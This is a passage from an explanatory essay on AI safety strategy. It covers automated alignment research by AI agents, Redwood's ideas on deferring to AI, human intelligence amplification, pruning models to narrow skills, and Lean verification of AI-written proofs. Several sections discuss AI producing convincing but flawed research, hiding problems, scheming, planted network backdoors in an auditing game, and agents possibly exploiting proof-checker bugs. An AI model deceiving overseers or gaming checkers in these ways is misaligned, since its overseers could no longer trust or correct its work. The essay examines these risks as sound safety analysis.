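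Another of their experiments is closer to what the Superalignment team had in mind, since it used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% in simulated conversations covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This doesn't mean that Anthropic could skip the rest of its training, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for these simulated conversations, and released models have to behave well in far more than ten respects.

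### When nobody supplies the score

Kirgis and colleagues also used Opus 4.8, but gave it research questions that had no score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional money for chips and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

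They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Most of the project's collaborators had not expected this. The original authors found the literature reviews impressive and the initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

The agents showed poor judgement in between. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for something weaker. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. When the AI reviews came back negative, the agents added caveats and never started over, although both agents had more than half of their model budget left. The agent working on data tables concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector of the required kind could exist,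 which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

This supports Wentworth's view of where the bottleneck is. Both studies used the same model, so the task probably explains much of the difference in success. Chen and colleagues' agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea worked and then try again, while the agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what would count as success.

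Two papers are a tiny sample, though. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way, which makes it less likely that a fault in the original setup caused the failures. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

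### Research that only looks good

The failures in the agents' papers were easy to see, which makes them safer than failures that go unnoticed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if no AI sabotages the research, automated work could contain serious errors that both people and AI systems miss. A laboratory that wrongly believes it has aligned its next model will build it, when it could have waited had it known it had no solution. Bowkis and colleagues think this is a real danger because important parts of alignment research have no clear criterion of success and are hard to supervise.

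The results depend heavily on the judges, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten out of 100 proposals are sound, and the judges accept 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the others. They accept 27, of which nine are sound. Now suppose developers train the AI on the judges' verdicts and it gets better at producing convincing proposals, so that the judges accept 60% of the unsound ones. They then accept 63, which makes the programme appear more than twice as productive, but still only nine are sound.

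In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares people who hand alignment research over to an AI with a client who hires an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The expert may deliver work that looks right and hide its problems, or both may wrongly believe they have understood each other. Even a well-meaning expert may have to ignore the client's confused instructions and guess. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main bottleneck, however able the expert is.

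The rejection of the two papers is only limited reassurance, because their reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew about as much as anyone commissioning such work could. A laboratory that asks an AI to solve an unsolved problem will have no such reviewers. It might well have believed that the detector was impossible and dropped a promising line of research.

### Checkable work and partial progress

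Joe Carlsmith accepts that some alignment research is hard to judge but thinks people can start with the rest. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, such as machine-checked mathematics. He then wants to use this research to help automate conceptual work, which lacks such tests. Chen and colleagues' results suggest how that might happen. A model that is less sycophantic and more open about its uncertainty would give better advice on questions that nobody can check, if the improvement carries over to those questions. That is a big assumption, because none of their benchmarks measures honesty about unsolved theoretical problems.

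Other sciences also have trouble judging AI's work, so companies have commercial reasons to solve the problem. Carlsmith takes only a little comfort from this in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, because mistakes in those sciences may matter less and the solutions may arrive too late for alignment.

Automated alignment research doesn't have to solve everything at once to be useful. Carlsmith imagines a developer with a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range, so extending the range a little helps even if superintelligence remains far outside it.

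Estimates of how much ordinary experimental research can improve safety are guesses. In one online debate, a supporter guessed that a huge and very well-executed programme of it could reduce the risk of AI takeover from 50% to 5%. A critic replied that the methods would tend to fail together, and that if such research were most of what alignment needs, funders should be spending a billion dollars on human researchers to do it now.

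Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* deals with the point where people can no longer check the work and are handing nearly all of it to AI, including strategic decisions. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, would prefer to gain more time first. If that isn't possible, it recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme against people. They would also be fast enough, since an AI with the ability of a top human expert might work more than 30 times as fast as the expert.

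The hope is that these systems can be good enough to make their successors better without being perfect. Redwood calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". As an invented example, suppose a system gets a share e of important decisions wrong and its successor gets e²/0.1 wrong. The share then shrinks with each successor if it starts below 10% and grows if it starts above. Starting from 5%, it falls to 2.5% and then to about 0.6%, while starting from 20%, it rises to 40%.

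Nobody knows where the real threshold is, or how to tell which side of it a system is on. Redwood is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but is unsure how easily developers could reach it. If the AI systems get a good start, which is much of the difficulty, Redwood estimates a better than 90% chance that they would manage the risks with a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers. Redwood considers scheming a large part of the problem, but its discussion mostly sets scheming aside and assumes that other work has dealt with it. Its idea of partial deference is easier to defend, because people can hand over one kind of task at a time and keep the decisions they still make better than AI does.

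### Are these systems still limited?

The base model in Loom has little agency, and a critic only comments on work. Automated researchers have no comparable restriction. Opus 4.8 is a general model, and in both experiments it searched the web, wrote and ran code, and trained other models. Chen and colleagues imposed rules, a fixed training budget and hidden test data, but a laboratory can quickly change all of these. The model's own limit is its weak research judgement, which developers are working to improve. The systems Redwood describes would match top human experts, and by the time people deferred to them fully, outside controls would no longer be enough to contain them.

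The same agents can speed up AI development as easily as safety research. If Chen and colleagues replaced their safety benchmarks with tests of programming ability, their system would search for ways to make models more capable. Kirgis and colleagues cite a report by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat a human baseline at making a small language model train faster. Mistakes are also easier to correct in ordinary AI research, because a failed attempt to make a model more capable usually shows up in its scores. Automation may therefore help ordinary AI research more than alignment research, unless laboratories give safety a larger share of the agents.

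A laboratory might slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI by restricting what its agents can do in AI research. Anthropic has deliberately limited one of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5, in frontier AI research and development. But alignment research consists largely of training and testing models, so a restriction broad enough to slow AI development is likely to hinder safety work too. Anthropic's restriction has already kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing the company's best system. They are trying to get access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for their next experiments.

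## Augmenting human intelligence: board games and genomic prediction

If people can't judge the work of automated researchers, one response is to make people more capable. Steering a language model by hand extends a person's abilities only while the model is running, but two other proposals would make people better at thinking even without the machine. In one, experts study a program that surpasses them in a single subject. In the other, parents use a statistical predictor to choose an embryo that is likely to grow into a more intelligent person. Both can work with very narrow systems, which are fairly easy to keep limited. It is much less clear how much either would help, or how soon.

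### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its network still represented many of the concepts human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

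When AlphaZero examines a position, its network produces thousands of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in these numbers, which they wrote as a vector v. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations, so for any position there is a line of play it prefers and others it rejects. They looked for the simplest v that satisfies, at every step t of the line:

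v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t)

z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) gives 5 for the preferred line and 3 for the rejected one, so it could represent something that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses.

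Most vectors that pass this test are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To get advanced ideas, they started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teachability check removed 97.6% of the candidates.

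To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in grandmasters' games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' did, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. At these rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without any description of the concepts.

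| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated to the same square. The resulting weakness let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. By the usual count, that trades nine points of material for six, and White would be lost without the pawn move.

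The gains are impressive for players with so little left to learn, but the experiment was small. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If each concept is one observation, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves.

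The most useful addition to the experiment would be a comparison group that studied ordinary AlphaZero puzzles. The early version of AlphaZero learned more from selected positions than from random ones, but nobody checked whether grandmasters do too. The experiment suggests that people can learn from AlphaZero, but it doesn't show that anyone had to look inside AlphaZero for them to do so.

### Go players after AlphaGo

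*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the superhuman program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

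The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and strong programs became available. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the move that first departed from known sequences was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

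Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of this. Shin and colleagues found similar improvement among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer matched any earlier sequence of moves. They also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's line.

The study compares players before and after the new programs appeared, so something else might have helped them. Better evidence on causes comes from Korean players doing military service, who had no access to the programs. According to the summary in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), these players didn't improve significantly, while those with access did.

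The evidence from chess is less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, but no significant effect yet from the latest neural-network programs. Chess players had used very strong programs since the 1990s, whereas Go players first faced superhuman programs in 2016. The largest gains may come from first contact with a much better player, and later programs may add little.

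Learning also doesn't close the gap between human players and AI. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games. Taken literally, that difference means a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600. Human players have improved a great deal, but they still couldn't reliably tell a good move by such a program from a subtle mistake, and overseers of advanced AI might face the same problem.

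### Microscope AI

Go players learned by watching programs play. Learning from a general AI in this way would require people either to let it act or to read answers that might manipulate them. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has suggested an alternative called microscope AI, which Evan Hubinger described in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Developers would train a model to predict data, then inspect its network to find out what it has learned about the world. People would use that knowledge to decide what to do.

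If Google Translate were used as a microscope rather than as a tool or an oracle, a linguist would read the rules and patterns its network had discovered instead of asking it to translate sentences. Because nobody would rely on the model's answers, it would have fewer opportunities to mislead its users. The protection is incomplete, since a model could in principle learn internal patterns that only look harmless to an inspector.

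Olah thought that with enough effort, people could translate a neural network into code they understood, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expected networks to get easier to read as they approached human ability, because they would form clearer concepts. Beyond that level, he expected their concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien. AlphaZero is well past human level in chess, and Schut and colleagues struggled to describe the concepts they found in it. They taught them through examples instead, which works in chess because a grandmaster can play through the moves and see why they are good.

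Their method is only a partial microscope, because they ran AlphaZero's search and used its internal numbers mainly to choose which examples the players saw. A true microscope would give the players the idea itself.

Olah agreed with much of Gwern's commercial argument for agents and thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with them. He hoped that a group of developers with a large lead might manage without agents for a while. He also accepted that understanding networks better would probably speed up AI development, since developers could use what they learned to build stronger models.

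### The case for smarter researchers

Some of the people most worried about AI would rather have better human researchers than stronger AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes online as tsvibt, argues for this in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). He says that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Building AI that benefits people is harder than building AI that causes havoc, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than wounding one. He also thinks the first serious mistake with AGI would be fatal, so people couldn't learn by trial and error and would have to rely on theory and foresight.

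As Benson-Tilsen understands him, Yudkowsky mainly hopes that very intelligent people will solve alignment after someone finds a way to delay AGI. Carlsmith reports that Soares and other leaders of the institute also want enhanced humans to come first. Unlike an AI clever enough to solve alignment, an enhanced researcher would have a human brain and a human childhood. She could also judge other people's proposals, which would help with Wentworth's problem of the client who doesn't understand what the expert delivers, but everyone else would then have the same trouble judging her work.

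The obvious objection is that some of these people would work on making AI more powerful. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter researchers would see the danger sooner and that their warnings would be harder to dismiss. He also uses a version of the "reversal test", which asks whether a change in the opposite direction would be good. He thinks few people would say that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and since today's level is unlikely to be the best possible, he argues that more intelligence would probably help.

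The test is weaker than it looks, because if AI is the main danger and progress depends on a few thousand very able researchers, a less intelligent humanity might well be safer from AI, though worse off in many other ways. Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that a society that reliably turns talent into dangerous technology has a problem that will itself take a lot of thought to fix.

### How much embryo selection could add

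Parents using IVF can already have their embryos scored. The clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A predictor called a polygenic score then adds up the tiny estimated effects of many genetic variants. This is a very limited system, a weighted sum that returns one number per embryo.

The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score is:

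gain = (expected maximum of n draws) × (spread of predicted scores among siblings)

The first term is the average highest value among n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so going from ten embryos to a hundred less than doubles it. The spread depends on the predictor. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so if a predictor explains a share R² of the variation in the population, the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 15 × √R². Siblings share parents, so the variance among them is about half as large, and the spread is about 15 × √(R²/2).

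With ten embryos and a predictor that explains 12% of the variation, the spread is 3.7 IQ points and the expected gain is 1.54 × 3.7, or 5.7 points. The table gives the expected gain in IQ points for other cases.

| Variation explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 12% | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

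*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 points for the best of ten embryos. This matches the last row, which assumes a far better predictor than anyone had at the time. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* put the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten, based on evidence that common variants explain at least a third of the variation in test scores. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that existing predictors could achieve a gain of about 2.5 points. In their data from large families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest.

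Predictors have improved since then. Benson-Tilsen cites one that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. Herasight, a company that began selling embryo scores in 2025, reported one that explains roughly 16%, which would give about 6.5 IQ points when selecting from ten embryos. This is the company's own figure. The best predictors would give more than twice the gain Karavani estimated, but only about half of what Shulman and Bostrom calculated.

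Real gains would usually be smaller. Many couples have fewer than ten viable embryos, and some embryos don't lead to a birth. Predictors trained on the general population also capture some effects of family environment. If educated parents tend to pass on certain variants and also fill the house with books, the predicted effect of those variants includes some of the effect of the books. Siblings grow up in the same house, so that part doesn't help parents choose between embryos. If it accounts for 30% of the predicted effect, a gain of 5.7 points falls to about 4. Predictors are also less accurate for people whose ancestry is rare in the data, which come mostly from Europeans.

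Raising average IQ by a few points could still matter because more people would have very high scores. Among 10,000 people with an average IQ of 100, about 13 score above 145. If the average rose by 6 points and the spread stayed the same, about 47 would. But it would take 10,000 selected births to add those 34 people, few of whom would go into AI safety.

### The more ambitious plans

Benson-Tilsen wants a much larger change. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, his goal is for many people to have intelligence seven standard deviations above average, a level that only about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. He believes people now alive can't solve the philosophical problems in alignment in the time available.

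To get there, he would build a genome with far more favourable variants than any embryo from ordinary IVF. One method is to repeat selection over several rounds of cell division in the laboratory, without waiting for children to grow up. He estimates that this could shift the genetic score by ten standard deviations. A predictor that explains a ninth of the variation has a correlation of one third with IQ, so the expected gain would be 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 IQ points, which is less than half of his goal. The estimate also assumes that effects measured in ordinary people still add up in a genome unlike any that has existed.

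Selection can work without knowing which variants matter, because a child inherits long stretches of DNA together and a variant with no effect can indicate a useful one nearby. But editing needs to change the variant that causes the effect. If ten neighbouring variants are equally likely to be the cause, changing one of them gives on average a tenth of the benefit of changing the right one. Larger studies can narrow down the candidates, but this uncertainty makes editing much less predictable than the accuracy of a polygenic score suggests. A variant that raises IQ may also affect health or personality.

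Benson-Tilsen considers another problem the main bottleneck. For a healthy child to develop, the chemical marks that control which genes are active have to be in the right state, and nobody fully knows how to achieve this in a lab-grown cell.

Treating adults would be faster but would probably raise intelligence less. He optimistically estimates that editing genes in adult brains could add at most two to three standard deviations, because many of the genes have already had their effect. Connecting brain areas through implants might require more than a million connections, while current devices provide fewer than 10,000 and their electrodes kill neurons.

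### Consent, fairness and the law

One objection to genetic enhancement is that a future child can't consent to it. A reply is that no child consents to their genes, and Benson-Tilsen adds that parents could also select for health and sanity. This is more convincing for embryo selection than for editing. If parents pick a different embryo, a different child is born, so the chosen child hasn't lost a better life, whereas a child harmed by an editing mistake might otherwise have been healthy. De Araujo is right to treat the two methods separately in *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement*.

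Critics also fear a genetic upper class and a return to eugenics. Defenders answer that twentieth-century eugenics relied on coercion, whereas parents would choose whether to use genomic prediction. But once enough parents choose it, others can feel pressure to do the same. IVF is also expensive, so without public funding the first children born this way would mostly have wealthy parents. Benson-Tilsen argues that widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain a dangerous minority, but he accepts that a technology available only to a few could do the opposite.

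Companies may also promise too much. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a study that compared choosing among ten embryos by score with choosing at random. For most diseases, the reduction in risk was very small and highly uncertain. Requiring companies to state the expected gain and its range clearly would answer part of this objection.

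Laws on embryo selection and editing vary widely. American clinics can offer embryo scores for intelligence, while Britain permits embryo testing only for serious medical conditions. Many countries prohibit the birth of children from edited embryos. Since late 2015, Congress has blocked American regulators from considering trials of embryo editing, and in 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui after he produced the first edited babies. Supporters of enhancement can reasonably argue that safety rules should change as the evidence improves, but little evidence exists yet on editing many variants at once.

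### Two decades against four months

People can learn quickly from programs. The grandmasters improved during a single study, and Go professionals improved within about two years of getting strong programs. But leading AI models also improve a lot in two years. If the length of tasks they can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in that time.

Genetic enhancement is far slower. A child conceived in October 2026 would be about 18 months old at the end of 2028. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor by then. The child would turn 20 in 2047 and need several more years to become a researcher. One commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, who had studied the subject for a few years before moving to AI alignment, doubted there was time for even one generation.

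Benson-Tilsen thinks there is probably enough time, and argues that delaying AGI only helps if people have a way out of the problem. This is a fair argument for starting research now, in case an agreement does hold AI back for decades. Without such an agreement or an unexpected slowdown, enhanced children will grow up too late to help with the first very powerful systems.

They might not have better judgement about AI safety, either. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a very imperfect but sufficient stand-in for problem-solving ability. No genetic study measures whether someone can spot a flaw in an alignment proposal or resist the appeal of a well-paid job building AI. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree sharply about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so intelligence at that level doesn't settle the question. Much smarter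 people might converge on the truth, but we can only hope so, since nobody has met anyone that intelligent.

The board-game approach has a different weakness, which is that it relies on clear feedback. KataGo can score every move, and a Go player who adopts a bad idea starts losing. No program can yet evaluate alignment research this way, and an AI good enough to teach the subject might already be too capable to trust.

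Olah's "auditing game" is a more promising way to train human judgement, because the answers are known. One researcher secretly alters a network, for example to make it label any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to find the change by inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes. Olah ranked this kind of auditing as the most important use of his research, well ahead of microscope AI. Researchers can practise it now and measure whether they improve, at least at finding faults that another person thought to plant.

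## Can a capable model be made narrow and kept narrow?

AlphaZero and polygenic scores are narrow because their developers gave them only one thing to learn. The most capable models today are broad, so a laboratory that wants a narrow one has to train a new model on a single subject or remove everything outside that subject from a broad model. Michaud and colleagues tried both approaches with small networks and found a different problem with each.

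### Learning a narrow skill from broad data

Their main task uses strings of ones and zeros. The parity of a group of digits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each of the first few digits in a string is a switch for a particular group of the remaining digits. The network has to output the parity of all the switched-on groups combined.

Suppose two switches are followed by the digits 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first switch stands for the first two digits and the second switch for the last two.

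| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |

A network that can do the first two rows can do the third by taking the parity of its two answers. But it has to learn from examples which digits each switch stands for.

The real experiment had four switches, each standing for four of 64 digits. The composite skill, with all four switches on, depended on 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple skills and the composite one, and another 40 on the composite skill alone. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 networks trained on the mixture learned the composite skill, typically within 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite skill alone learned it, although each batch of their training data contained as many composite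 examples.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found only some of the digits does no better than guessing. Even with 15 of the 16, the missing digit changes the answer half the time. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64 but only 635,376 ways to choose four, so the simple skills replace one impractically large search with four manageable ones. Networks with two hidden layers can work out the four parities first and then combine them. They also learned much faster than networks with one hidden layer, only 19 in 40 of which succeeded.

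If real subjects work like this, a model trained only on advanced mathematics might never learn things it could have learned if it had also been trained on school arithmetic. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such a strong effect. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a huge library of text. The simple skills in the experiment were also parts of the composite one, so the result supports teaching a subject from the basics up, but it is little evidence that a mathematical model needs to learn unrelated subjects such as cooking.

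### Cutting a broad network down

The other option is to train a broad network and then prune it, which means deleting the parts that the wanted skill doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity skills and tried to keep only one family. They measured how much the error on the wanted skill changed when they removed each neuron, and deleted neurons starting with those that mattered least. They then trained the network on the wanted skill for another 1,000 steps, which is enough to repair the skill but too few to learn it from scratch.

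After researchers pruned a network as much as the wanted skill allowed, a little retraining could often bring back part of the unwanted skill too. How much came back depended heavily on the network's random starting weights. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its skills in separate neurons, so one neuron may serve both skills, and deleting it would damage the wanted one.

A sparsity penalty changes this. During further training on the wanted skill alone, Michaud and colleagues added a cost to the error:

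penalty = λ × (sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights))

λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two neurons with two weights each. If the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the sum is 7. If they are (3, 4) and (0, 0), it is only 5, so the penalty favours packing the same weights into fewer neurons. Weights that serve only the unwanted skill add to the penalty without reducing the error, and training shrinks them. After 10,000 steps of this, Michaud and colleagues could prune more neurons than before, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

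They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. Deleting neurons made its predictions much worse, but a little retraining on Python restored them. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models did better than models trained from scratch and models trained to imitate a larger Llama. Pruning therefore looks like an efficient way to make a small specialist model.

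Michaud and colleagues didn't test what else the pruned language models could still do, so it's unknown whether pruning makes a model safe. There are two reasons to doubt that it removed much of the unwanted knowledge. First, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, so the method apparently found no separate set of Python neurons. Second, plain pruning followed by retraining was more efficient than the sparsity penalty in the language models, but it had left unwanted skills behind in the parity networks.

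### Mathematics: from a specialist to general models

For about a year, specialist AI systems seemed able to lead in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on about 80 million mathematical statements, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). Before solving a hard problem, AlphaProof also generated millions of similar problems and trained on them. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Only five of the 609 human contestants solved the hardest of the four.

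In 2025 DeepMind entered Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model that writes proofs in ordinary language, in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard, as did an experimental general model from OpenAI. The mathematician Eom Sang-il told Dong-A Ilbo that AlphaProof was slow because it had to prove any theorem missing from Lean's library, whereas the general model could cite it. AlphaProof's training also relied on a general model, since DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate problems into Lean.

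The general models then moved on to research. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had been working on a Lean proof of the theorem himself. A few days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean.

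The Riemann hypothesis is another of the seven. It dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to try it, and Claude failed but improved a related result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

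### How people checked a proof that nobody had read

Someone who read 1,000 lines a day would need more than 46 years to read Alpöge's code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) nevertheless certified the proof a day after its release. Mathlib is Lean's shared mathematical library, and its contributors answered four questions:

| Question | Evidence |
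| --- | --- |
| Does the Lean statement mean what mathematicians mean? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's version |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official checker and several others accepted it |

The first answer is stronger than it might look, because neither Alpöge nor Claude chose the wording of the formal statement for this proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement more than a year earlier. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log of his own checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports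 that one independent checker got through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so it helps that many other people reproduced the proof file.

The certificate covers the original hypothesis but doesn't mention the more general version that Alpöge also claims. Mathematicians still have to work out why the proof works. No human yet fully understands it, according to the Fields medallist James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By early December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

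Only the proof checker stayed narrow. Lean's checker, called the kernel, is a small piece of ordinary software that accepts or rejects finished proofs. It can't suggest a proof, argue with anybody or learn from the proofs it checks, and it stays just as narrow however capable the system that wrote the proof becomes.

A narrow checker can still have bugs. In 2026, AI agents became very good at finding them, including in Lean's kernel, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. The programmer Joachim Breitner considers this theoretical so far, and writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try it unless asked to. His response was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's supervision,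 according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026).

This is less circular than it sounds, because the official kernel checked Claude's proof about con-leche. Bugs in the compiler could still cause errors, so Breitner also used AI to translate the checker into another programming language. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to pass all of these programs and the others people contributed.

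Proof checkers can't detect whether a formal statement means what people intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Longer statements are harder to judge. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups.

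For safety research, this is an encouraging example of people using a very capable system without having to trust it or understand its work. The approach also applies to software. The Tom's Hardware article *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how general Gemini agents wrote millions of lines of Lean to show that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. But "this model won't deceive its users" has no accepted formal definition, so a proof checker can help with only part of alignment research.

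### Where specialists still lead

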